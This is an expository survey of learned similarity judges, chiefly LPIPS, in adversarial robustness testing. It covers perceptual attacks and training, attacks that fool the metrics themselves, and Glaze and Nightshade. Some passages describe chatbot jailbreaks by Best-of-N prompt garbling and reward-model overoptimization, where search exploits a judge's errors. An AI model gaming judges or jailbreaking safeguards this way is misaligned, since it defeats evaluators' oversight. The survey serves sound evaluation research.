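# Learned models as judges of imperceptible and meaning-preserving changes

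## What a similarity judge does and how it can be wrong

Many tests of machine-learning systems change an input and check how a model responds. For example, a test might slightly alter the pixels of a photograph or reword a request that a chatbot would refuse. Such a test is informative only if people would accept that the input is still "the same" in some sense. If the change turns a cat into a dog, an image classifier that switches its label from "cat" to "dog" has made no mistake. Testers used to rely on people or simple arithmetic on pixels to judge whether the input was still the same. Now they often use a neural network, which makes mistakes of its own.

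*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports one such test on photographs from a hundred categories of the ImageNet collection. A program adjusts a photograph's pixels step by step to push an image classifier towards a wrong label. It also runs the original and altered versions through a network called AlexNet and measures how far apart the two sets of internal activations are. The attempt counts as a success if the classifier errs while that distance stays under a fixed bound, which is taken to mean that the picture looks the same. By this count, which involved no human judges, the most robust classifier in the study labelled 72.6% of the untouched photographs correctly and 2.4% of the altered ones.

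The change to the pixels is a perturbation. An adversarial example is an input changed so that a model makes a mistake, although people would still treat it as the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The threat model is the stated set of changes that the attacker may make. In this test, it includes every change that keeps the network distance under the bound. That distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images using a network's internal features. LPIPS acts here as a judge, meaning a trained model whose verdict is used in place of a person's. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluation counts as successful, so it depends on the judge as well as on the attack.

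### Why networks took the place of people

The test is meant to measure the distance between two images as people see them, with a threshold below which nobody can tell the images apart. Laidlaw and colleagues define this distance but then replace it, because a program cannot easily compute it or optimise against it.

Asking people is slow and costs money. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for human studies of altered images, plans for 18 minutes per participant at around £9 an hour, after a colour-blindness test and a comprehension check. That is affordable for a single study of finished images, but not when the attack itself produces thousands of candidates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends a chatbot many randomly garbled copies of the same harmful prompt, with up to 10,000 tries per prompt. For the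 study's 100 prompts, that could mean a million responses from each chatbot. The whole study, which covered five attacks and four chatbots, collected 6,642 human labels.

Even with more money, human judges could not supply gradients. A white-box attack uses the target classifier's internal weights to compute the gradient of its error, meaning how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that error, and then changes all the pixels at once to raise it. To keep the picture looking the same, the attack also needs the gradient of similarity. A network can compute this gradient thousands of times over, whereas a person can only answer "same" or "different".

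Before learned networks, researchers usually approximated human judgments of image similarity with a pixel norm. For an original image x₀ and an altered image x, this is (Σ|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), summed over all pixel values. With p = 2 it is straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single value. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in attacks, half of them because other papers had done so.

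The standard objection to measuring similarity with a norm is a one-pixel shift. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black value turns white and every white value turns black. This is the largest change in norm that the image allows, yet it still looks like the same set of stripes. The effect is less extreme in ordinary photographs, but the objection still applies. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed people pairs of photographs side by side and warned them that one might be shifted. People called the pair the same in 80.7% of responses when the shift was one pixel, compared with 93.3% when there was no shift. A one-pixel shift is therefore not quite invisible to viewers who are looking for it.

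Norms can also miss changes that people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see while barely changing the norm. Choosing a different value of p does not solve this problem. Sen and colleagues had 42 people strengthen a perturbation by key press until they could just notice it. On a photograph of a cat, the perturbation altered 288 red values. The median participant noticed it at strength 62 when those values were scattered at random, but at strength 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At equal strength, the two perturbations have the same norm for every p, so no pixel norm can account for the difference.

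Networks predicted what people see better than norms did, which is the case for using them, but they do not reproduce human vision. Sen and colleagues also tested a distance taken from a network's internal representation, and it did not fit their participants' judgments either. Ghildyal and Liu used each metric to determine which of two distorted images was closer to a reference, then shifted the distorted images by one pixel and repeated the comparison. On small images (64 pixels across), the result reversed in 12.3% of cases for the straight-line pixel distance and 6.8% for LPIPS.

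### What "the same" can mean

People who run these tests use "the same" for at least five different things:

- Can people tell the two items apart? They have to see both. In the human study of Laidlaw and colleagues, online workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and answered "same" or "different".
- Does the item look altered? Here people see only the changed version. A portrait with a new hair colour can pass easily, though anybody who has the original next to it spots the change.
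- Does its label or meaning survive? Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter. The viewers notice the cropping and do not care, as long as they can watch the fight.
- Is its quality as good? Someone who rewrites a text to strip out a watermark (a hidden statistical signal that marks it as machine-written) wants the result to read as well as before. The wording may be quite different.
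- Does the response still carry out the original request? In a jailbreak, an attempt to get a chatbot to do something it should refuse, the prompt can change beyond recognition. What counts is whether the answer does the harmful task that the attacker first had in mind.

A change that preserves an image's meaning is often still visible, so a careful definition must specify which property it requires. Fazlija and colleagues count an image as adversarial only if people give it the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified it looks stays within a set tolerance of their rating for untouched images.

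*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verdict on a changed image can depend on whether the test is that it keeps its label or that it looks untouched. The attack reached an average success rate of 89.9% across nine classifiers, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.235 from the originals. Eight people then viewed single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged clean images to be original in 91.5% of trials and the attack's images in 19.0%. The study is small, and the paper treats the result only as a directional signal. The average LPIPS distance doesn't establish whether the images pass either test. Roughly four in five fail if they must look untouched, but most may well pass if they only have to keep their label, which the participants weren't asked about.

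A similarity judge returns a number even when it doesn't measure the property in question, so the mismatch is easy to miss. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to fool classifiers while preserving an image's natural appearance and content, and reports FID as one measure. FID compares the statistics of a network's features across a whole set of images with those of a reference set. A good score is some evidence that the set looks natural overall, but it cannot show that any particular picture kept its content.

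### False successes and missed successes

Once the question is fixed, a judge can be wrong in two ways. A false success is an attack that the judge counts as successful but people would not. A missed success is an attack that worked by human standards but that the judge rejects.

In a hypothetical example, an attack makes 200 attempts and the judge counts 100 as successes, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 50%. People then check those 100 cases and accept 40. The other 60 are false successes, so the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right) is 40%. The human-adjusted success rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

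Suppose people would have accepted 10 of the 100 attempts that the judge rejected. Then the attack actually worked 50 times and the judge found 40 of them, a recall of 80%. Recall is usually unknown. Schwinn and colleagues, for instance, gave their human labellers only responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, because nearly all the rest would have been plain refusals and would have used up the budget.

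False successes make an attack look stronger than it is and the model or defence under attack look weaker. Missed successes do the reverse. Sen and colleagues describe both errors for images checked by a human inspector. If the distance measure accepts a change that the inspector would notice, the attack is futile. If it rejects a change that the inspector would overlook, the defender gets a false sense of security, having ruled out an attack that would get through. That missed success may never appear in the data, because the attacker isn't allowed to try it under the threat model. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) similarly require any image distance to be large when people see a large difference and small when they see the images as similar.

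The judge's errors have a less predictable effect on claims that a defence *improves* matters, because these claims compare two rates and the errors need not be equal in both. Suppose a defence changes the style of the model's responses in a way that removes all 60 false successes from the earlier 100 but stops none of the 40 real ones. The counted successes drop from 100 to 40, so the defence appears to block 60% of attacks when it has blocked none. False successes normally count against a defence, but they can also create the improvement that its paper reports.

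### Why search finds a judge's errors

Developers usually validate a judge on a held-out set of ordinary items, and its average agreement with people on such a set can be very high. That average can overstate how well the judge agrees with people under attack, because an attack selects for items that mislead the judge.

Suppose a harm judge (a judge that decides whether a response carries out a harmful request) wrongly flags one harmless response in 100, which would be an excellent score on most validation sets. Suppose also that the chatbot under test never complies with any request. An attack that gets one try per prompt will have a measured success rate of about 1%. If an attack gets 100 tries per prompt, and a prompt counts as broken when the judge flags any of them, the same judge and chatbot will produce a rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the judge's errors are independent. With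 the 10,000 tries of Best-of-N, the rate would be practically 100%.

In that example, the attack collects the judge's errors by accident. Other attacks include the judge's score in the objective they optimise, so each step of the search moves towards a better score, whether or not that score is correct. For images, the judge is typically a constraint, and the program looks for the most damaging change that keeps the LPIPS distance within a set limit. This pushes the search towards images where LPIPS underestimates the real change. Kettunen and colleagues searched LPIPS for both kinds of violation and found both without much trouble.

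This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter here. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the true quantity plus noise, so selecting on the measure selects partly on the noise. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will pick some tall people who cannot play. In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated.

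Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the regressional case in numbers. Let a judge's score be S = X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected true quality of an item with score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any high score is noise. On this account, true quality still rises as the search raises the score, but more slowly than the score does.

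The experiments used reward models, which are judges trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A large reward model stood in for the human, and smaller ones learned from its labels. A language model then wrote n answers, a small judge picked the one it scored highest, and the large model scored that answer. As n grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The curve fits d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual output, and α and β are constants for a given judge. It peaks at d = α/(2β). Simple noise cannot produce that fall, so something more like the extremal mechanism must be at work. The "true" score here also comes from a model, so the experiment shows a small judge diverging from a large one, and not directly from people.

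An attack can also produce inputs outside the judge's range without using the judge. Schwinn and colleagues point out that adversarial prompts can produce distorted text quite unlike the harmful responses on which developers trained the judge. Some researchers who build image attacks have responded by reporting more measures, which helps if the measures fail on different images. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality indices because individual indices can disagree about adversarial images and an optimiser can attack the indices themselves.

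A judge can remain useful under some search. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, mild selection improved the true score before heavy selection lowered it. When Laidlaw and colleagues showed people images from their own attack, which searched directly against LPIPS, the LPIPS distance still tracked how often people saw a difference. How far a judge can be trusted seems to depend on how hard the attack searches and how loose a bound the test sets, and a validation score on ordinary pairs doesn't measure either.

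## LPIPS as the definition of an imperceptible image change

A classifier trained to resist one kind of attack usually remains vulnerable to others. If it was trained against tiny changes to every pixel value, an attacker can still fool it by bending the image slightly or shifting its colours. Training against several kinds of attack at once tends to weaken the defence against each, and nobody can list every kind in advance. To avoid needing such a list, Laidlaw and colleagues defined a threat model that includes every change people cannot see, whatever its form, and used LPIPS to determine which changes those are.

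### From human vision to a network distance

Let d\*(x₁, x₂) be the true perceptual distance between two images. People cannot tell the images apart when this distance is below a threshold ε\*, which may vary from image to image. For a photograph x, the ideal threat model contains every altered image x̃ with d\*(x, x̃) ≤ ε\* that the classifier mislabels. This excludes images with a conspicuous patch, even if the patch doesn't change the correct label.

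LPIPS stands in for d\*. It relies on a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and every position in the grid holds a list of numbers, one per channel, that record how strongly various patterns appear there. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations of certain layers. With AlexNet, these are its five convolutional layers.
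2. At each grid position, divide the list of channel values by its Euclidean length, so that its length becomes one. This keeps the mix of patterns at that position and discards their overall strength.
3. Divide everything in layer l by √(wₗhₗ), where wₗ and hₗ are the width and height of its grid. Otherwise layers with large grids would dominate, simply because they have more positions.
4. Join the results into one long vector, φ(x).
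5. Take the straight-line distance between the vectors of the two images:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The squared distance is therefore the sum of each layer's average squared difference per position. AlexNet's activations at these points are never negative, so each layer can contribute at most 2 and the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. Most of the AlexNet-based tests used a bound of 0.5.

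Richard Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS in 2018, also fitted weights for the activations to a dataset of human similarity judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights because the distance follows human vision well without them. Values from the two versions aren't interchangeable. Without the weights, the judge in these experiments is based only on AlexNet's training to label photographs and uses no data from human comparisons of images.

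With this distance in place, an altered image x̃ is a neural perceptual adversarial example for a classifier f and a photograph x with true label y if

f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε.

### Searching inside the bound

An attack finds such images by maximising a margin, which is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one. The classifier errs once the margin is positive. Under a pixel norm, the usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that raises the margin and then, if necessary, moves the image back inside the bound. Both operations are easy for a pixel norm but hard for LPIPS, because the set of images that LPIPS permits has an irregular shape that depends on a whole network.

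Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) approximates both. Near the current image, it treats the LPIPS network as a linear map J, which gives the change in each activation for a small change in each pixel. It then looks for the step δ that raises the margin most while ‖Jδ‖₂ stays below a set step size. The solution is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇f̂,

where ∇f̂ is the gradient of the margin. The inverse term stretches the step along pixel directions that barely move the judge's activations. The attack thus favours changes to which LPIPS is insensitive, whether or not people are insensitive to them too. Inverting such a large matrix is impractical, so a few rounds of a standard numerical method approximate the answer, and a further approximation pulls the image back inside the bound.

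The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty. It maximises

margin − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε),

so distance costs nothing inside the bound and costs steadily more outside it. The weight λ starts at 0.01. If the resulting image lies outside the bound, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again, for five rounds in all. An image that is still outside at the end gets pulled back in.

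Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of this second attack. At each step, it alters training photographs to be as damaging as possible within the LPIPS bound and then adjusts the classifier to label them correctly. In symbols, it looks for classifier parameters θ that minimise the average of

max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of loss(f(x̃), y).

The faster attack skips the search for λ and the final projection, so some training images exceed the bound. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding the projection cut the trained classifier's accuracy against a set of other attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection had a similar effect. The method's success evidently depends on how far the training images are from the originals, as well as on the choice of distance.

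### When the target supplies the distance

LPIPS measures distance with a network, which can be the classifier under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if the target classifier also supplies the distance, and externally bounded if another network does. Self-bounded attacks take less computation, but the distance is no longer independent of the classifier. In a self-bounded attack, LPIPS compares activations in the same layers that the classifier uses to compute its label, so the attack has to change the label while leaving those activations almost unchanged. This restricts the attack even when people would see no change in the image.

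The Lagrangian attack was much weaker when the classifier's own activations set the bound. A perceptually trained classifier then kept 39.6% or 53.8% accuracy on ImageNet-100, depending on the projection method, compared with 4.2% or 2.4% when AlexNet set the bound. The bound was 0.25 for the classifier's own activations and 0.5 for AlexNet, whose distances tend to be about twice as large, so the comparison is only approximate. With one of the projection methods, PPGD was about as strong in both cases, leaving 43.3% accuracy with the classifier's own bound and 45.2% with AlexNet's. The paper otherwise uses AlexNet for evaluation, so every classifier is tested with the same distance measure.

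PAT also has a self-bounded form, in which the distance changes as the classifier learns. In principle, training could become easier if the network grew more sensitive to small changes, because fewer altered images would then fall within the bound. The network would seem more robust without labelling any given image more reliably. Only attacks whose limit doesn't depend on the classifier can rule this out.

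### What the training achieved

The main experiment included five attacks that do not use LPIPS: one limits the largest change to any pixel value, one limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values, one alters the coefficients that JPEG files use to store an image, one warps the picture slightly and one recolours it. For accuracy against all five, a photograph counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, in per cent.

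| Training method | Untouched | Largest pixel change | Straight-line distance | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

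The self-bounded method did no better than training on straight-line distance against the first three attacks. The improvement from 12.3% to 32.5% comes from warping and recolouring, where straight-line training was weak. Training specifically on warping or recolouring gave a better defence against that attack (65.3% for warping and 69.3% for recolouring), but almost none against the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the wider protection by measuring the five kinds of altered image with each distance. Pixel norms give very different values for different kinds of change, so a bound that covered them all would have to be enormous. LPIPS gives them similar values, so a moderate bound can cover them all.

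LPIPS was used only for training and did not determine which of these five attacks succeeded, so its errors could not have inflated the 32.5%. The limits on the attacks do affect that figure, though, and some allowed more noticeable changes than others. In the paper's crowd study, people noticed the recolouring in 42% of pairs at the limit used here, compared with 11% to 17% for the other four attacks.

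LPIPS was the only test of whether pictures altered by the Lagrangian attack still looked the same. The 2.4% left by that attack therefore describes errors on imperceptible changes only if people did not notice the changes.

### What people saw

The crowd study tested the five types of perturbation above and the two perceptual attacks, each at three strengths. Online workers judged 2,800 image pairs as "same" or "different", giving about 14,000 answers in total. For pairs of identical images, 4.1% of answers were "different", which gives a baseline for guessing and inattention.

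Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Other trained networks gave somewhat lower correlations, and even an untrained network with random weights gave a higher correlation than straight-line pixel distance.

The correlation of 0.94 is high partly because it compares 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at three strengths, and averaging cancels out the variation between individual images. LPIPS could rank the attacks almost perfectly by visibility and still misjudge many single images, but a bound on LPIPS has to work for each image. Five of the seven attack types also don't use LPIPS, so their images show how the distance behaves on altered images in general and give little evidence about images optimised to keep the distance low.

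The two perceptual attacks do search against LPIPS, and people's answers about them differ at the same bound:

| LPIPS bound | "Different" answers, PPGD | "Different" answers, LPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

If LPIPS measured true perceptual distance, attacks limited to the same bound should produce roughly equally visible changes. At a bound of 0.5, however, people answered "different" three times as often for the Lagrangian attack's images as for PPGD's. LPIPS error may not explain the whole gap, because the bound is only a maximum and PPGD's images may have been further below it on average. Still, people reported the changes in 27% of cases, so calling them "imperceptible" is an overstatement.

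The classifier was vulnerable, although the exact figure of 2.4% depends partly on the judge. The attack lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 2.4%, or about 70 percentage points. If people rejected 27% of the successful attacks, accuracy would be roughly 21%. That estimate is probably too high, since some "different" answers are noise and an attacker who had to avoid visible changes could often find a subtler one. At the stricter bound of 0.25, the Lagrangian attack still caused errors on 76.5% of photographs, while only 14% of answers were "different".

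Some later papers use the word "imperceptible" more carefully. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average LPIPS distances of 0.09 to 0.40, depending on the size of the perturbation. The paper does not call any of these changes imperceptible, because a low value shows only that the measured distortion is lower. Going beyond that claim requires asking people, as Fazlija and colleagues later did with 346 participants, or attacking LPIPS directly to see where it fails.

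### Would a perfect distance already solve the task?

Defining the threat model this way also faces an objection in principle. If a distance matched human judgement perfectly, one could label any new picture by finding the closest picture with a known label, and would not need the classifier whose robustness the distance was supposed to test.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) proves that constructing a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as constructing a classifier that always gives the label people would give. A distance is aligned if, for any image x, every image people would give the same label as x is closer to x than any image they would label differently.

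The proof first builds a perfect classifier from an aligned distance. It keeps one labelled example of each class and gives a new image the label of the closest example. That label must be right, since examples from all other classes are further away. The proof then builds an aligned distance from a perfect classifier by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

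However, the lemma is about whether two images share a label, while the threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues is about whether a person can see the difference between them. Photographs of two different cats share a label but are easy to tell apart. The true perceptual distance d\* puts them far apart, so it isn't aligned in this sense and the lemma does not apply to it. Someone who had d\* could use it to label only pictures that look identical to one with a known label. The strict objection therefore applies to a metric that judges whether two images show the same kind of object, but not to one that judges whether they look identical.

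The objection still applies to LPIPS in a practical form. LPIPS has to be accurate on images that an attacker designed to mislead networks, and the classifier lacks that ability. AlexNet was trained in the ordinary way to label photographs, so there is no obvious reason to think it has that ability either.

Tramèr and colleagues also work out what happens when a test uses any misaligned distance over images. With such a distance, there is some picture x for which a picture with a different label is nearer than another picture with the same label. A bound tight enough to exclude the differently labeled picture also excludes the one with the same label, so the classifier may fail on a harmless change that the test never tries. If the bound is loose enough to include both, the classifier can pass the test only by giving the differently labeled picture the wrong label.

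Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with too loose a limit on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. One defence had a mathematical proof that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit to look like other digits, and 40 people took part in labelling the results. The defended model gave 96% of the altered digits their original label, but its labels matched people's labels on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, the match was 12%. The proof was correct, but the limit allowed changes that turned one digit into another, so part of the guaranteed robustness consisted of errors.

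An imperfect distance can still be useful. In the ImageNet-100 training results, a flawed distance produced classifiers that better resisted attacks measured in other ways. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, although they accept that attackers can fool every distance based on a neural network. They applied 150 corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at five severities, to 5,000 photographs and treated these as changes that preserve the label. For changes that alter the label, they used the difference between two photographs of different things.

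They then asked whether any threshold would separate the two groups. With the largest pixel change as the distance, any threshold that excluded the label-changing group also excluded many harmless corruptions. With DreamSim, a newer learned distance tuned on human similarity judgements, a threshold could admit most of the corruptions and exclude the label changes. This is decent evidence that DreamSim works for ordinary changes. But replacing one photograph with another is easy to detect, and nobody had optimised the corruptions to fool DreamSim.

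Muthukumar and colleagues also propose a distance of their own that needs no network. For a photograph x, it considers the directions u that lead towards images of other classes. The threat of a change δ is

max over u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change goes in direction u and g(x, u) is how far one can go before the true label changes. Blur may be a large change in pixels, but it goes only a short way towards any other class, so its threat is low. With the exact value of g, a perfect classifier would be fully robust at a threshold of 1, which removes the conflict that Tramèr's group described. Computing the exact value would require the true label of every possible image, so the circularity returns. The practical version estimates it from 50 training images per class and assumes that the label changes halfway to each of them.

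### LPIPS budgets for artwork

LPIPS also limits how far two widely used tools may alter artists' work. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that changes a digital artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The program moves the picture's features towards those of the same scene in another style and adds a penalty, α · max(LPIPS − p, 0), once the LPIPS distance from the original exceeds a budget p, set to 0.05 by default in the experiments. A survey of 1,156 members of the artist community measured whether they would tolerate the changes, which is a looser standard than whether they could not see them. At the default budget, over 92% were willing or very willing to post the altered version in place of the original. At a budget of 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible, 32.8% were still willing, and some explained that they would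 accept lower image quality for protection.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, use the same kind of penalty with a budget of 0.07. Nightshade aims to corrupt the generator itself, for instance by making it draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The paper describes the altered pictures as visually identical to the originals, but the 185 participants in its user study rated how well a corrupted generator's pictures matched their prompts, not how similar the altered pictures looked to the originals. The penalty is not a firm limit in either tool. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) makes this point about Glaze, whose images can exceed the budget if the gain in protection outweighs the penalty. To that paper's researchers, Glaze's images looked no more altered than those of two rival tools with a hard limit on pixel changes.

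### Perceptual training in 2025 and 2026

Perceptual adversarial training has become a common reference point, but it has not replaced pixel norms as the standard. Work on defences against mixed attacks, such as *TaFD* (2026) and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), still cites it. But RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranked models under pixel norms when Muthukumar and colleagues described it in 2025. They also noted that progress on the leaderboard had levelled off. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still defined an adversarial perturbation by its pixel norm.

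*DASH* (2025) observes that few attack methods aim specifically at changes that suit human perception. It combines several norm-based attacks and sets their budget with LPIPS and two other image measures. It reports higher success rates and better visual quality than an earlier perceptual attack, but it scores quality with the same three measures.

Pixel norms probably remain in use partly because they are convenient. An attack can pull an image back inside a pixel-norm bound exactly and with almost no computation. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that for network distances, an attack can do this only approximately and usually slowly. A norm bound also means the same thing for every classifier, whereas an LPIPS bound is meaningful only once everyone agrees on the network, layers and weights.

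## Attacks on image similarity metrics and attempts to harden them

LPIPS has to be accurate on images designed to mislead neural networks, so researchers have attacked it and other image distances directly. Every metric they tried gave some wrong results. Attempts to harden these metrics have worked best against small changes in pixel values, though learned metrics were meant to replace pixel differences as a measure of similarity.

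### Reversing a forced choice

Distances from different metrics aren't comparable, since a 10% rise in one doesn't mean the same as a 10% rise in another. Researchers usually compare metrics with people using a forced-choice test. People see a reference image and two distorted versions, and choose the one closer to the reference. A metric's accuracy is the share of trials in which it gives the smaller distance to the version people chose. Guessing would give about 50%.

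Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, turned this test into an attack. They took 36,344 trials from BAPPS, the dataset of human choices used to develop LPIPS, and kept the 12,227 in which all the human judges agreed. They then altered the version that the metric had ranked closer until the metric ranked it farther than the other. If people cannot see the alteration, their choices would stay the same, so each reversal is an error by the metric.

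One attack used the metric's gradients to change every pixel by at most about 4 of the 255 brightness steps. Another changed a single pixel by trial and error, using only the metric's output. The table shows the accuracy of six metrics before the attacks and the share of their correct choices that each attack reversed. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure without a neural network. WaDIQaM and DISTS are learned metrics, and LPIPS can use VGG instead of AlexNet as its network.

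| Metric | Accuracy before attack | Reversed, all pixels | Reversed, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3% | 99.9% | 31% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

LPIPS with AlexNet was the most accurate of the six metrics, but each attack reversed about four-fifths of its correct choices. DISTS was almost as accurate, and it withstood the first attack slightly better than plain pixel distance did, but did no better than pixel distance against the second. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to robustness. Accuracy also varies with the dataset. *JLD* (2026), which introduces another image distance, reports a forced-choice test on a different set of distorted photographs, in which DISTS agreed with human ratings in 93.0%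 of clear-cut trials and LPIPS with VGG in 82.9%. PSNR, a score computed from straight-line pixel distance, agreed in 81.2%.

Nobody asked people to judge the attacked images again, so the claim that they would not reverse their choices rests on Ghildyal and Liu's own visual checks. The claim is easy to accept for a change of four brightness steps, but harder to accept for the one-pixel attack, because the images were only 64 pixels across.

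The reversal rate also depends on how close the two versions are to begin with. On images from a compression challenge, the all-pixel attack reversed 99.5% of the correct choices made by straight-line pixel distance. On another dataset, filtered to trials with a strong human preference, it reversed 6.1%. These rates are useful for comparing metrics on the same images, but they aren't fixed properties of a metric.

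An attacker can fool a metric without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu slightly warped images to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, kept 2,726 whose changes they could not see, and tested them on 18 other metrics. The warped images reversed between 2% and 31% of those metrics' correct choices. Adding small pixel changes, also computed only from LPIPS, raised the range to between 10% and 43%. The older metrics that don't use neural networks were less accurate on average but also less affected. Even when an attack transfers poorly to a metric, that is weak evidence that the metric is robust. The warped images reversed only 3% of WaDIQaM's correct choices, but an attack aimed directly at WaDIQaM reversed nearly all of them.

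Models that score image quality have the same weakness, and people have practical reasons to exploit it. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, mention search engines that use quality scores when ranking images, and public benchmarks on which a developer could raise a score without producing better pictures. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an early attack that raised the score of any image by adding one fixed noise pattern. A later attack on quality models included SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS in its objective to keep its changes imperceptible, although all three metrics can themselves be fooled.

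### Two directions of error

In 2019, Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS in both directions, making similar-looking images score as far apart and different-looking images score as close. In the first attack, they kept the Euclidean pixel distance from the original small while maximizing the LPIPS distance. With VGG as the underlying network, the LPIPS distance averaged 3.1 times the mean distance between different photographs in their dataset.

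The other attack produced images that looked very different from the originals but counted as close under LPIPS. It moved the pixels of one photograph towards those of an unrelated one, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. In straight-line pixel distance, the resulting images were about 16 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were.

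The two errors have different consequences for the claim that a classifier is robust to all imperceptible changes. Let H be the set of altered images that people cannot tell from the original, and let T be the set of images within the LPIPS bound. The test checks for the classifier's mistakes in T, but the claim is about H, so a good result supports the claim only if T contains all of H.

When the metric assigns a large distance to images that look alike, part of H lies outside T, so the test never covers it. Loosening the bound does little to help, because a bound wide enough to include the images from the first attack by Kettunen and colleagues would also include many pairs of unrelated photographs. Other tests can cover some of the missing part of H, as the pixel-norm attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues did, but then LPIPS no longer defines the whole threat model.

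When a metric counts images that look different as close, the set T of allowed changes includes visible ones. If the classifier fails on these, the test wrongly records successful attacks. If the classifier handles everything in T correctly, the visible changes do not weaken the claim of robustness, unless they alter what the picture shows, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. This error therefore mainly undermines claims of vulnerability, while the opposite error, counting images that look alike as far apart, mainly undermines claims of robustness.

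LPIPS can also be an unreliable measure of visibility when nobody is attacking it. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), altered images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the originals, slightly less than the 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop. But the change was visible on close inspection in a minority of the images, so the paper does not claim that the changes are invisible.

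### Averaging over random transformations

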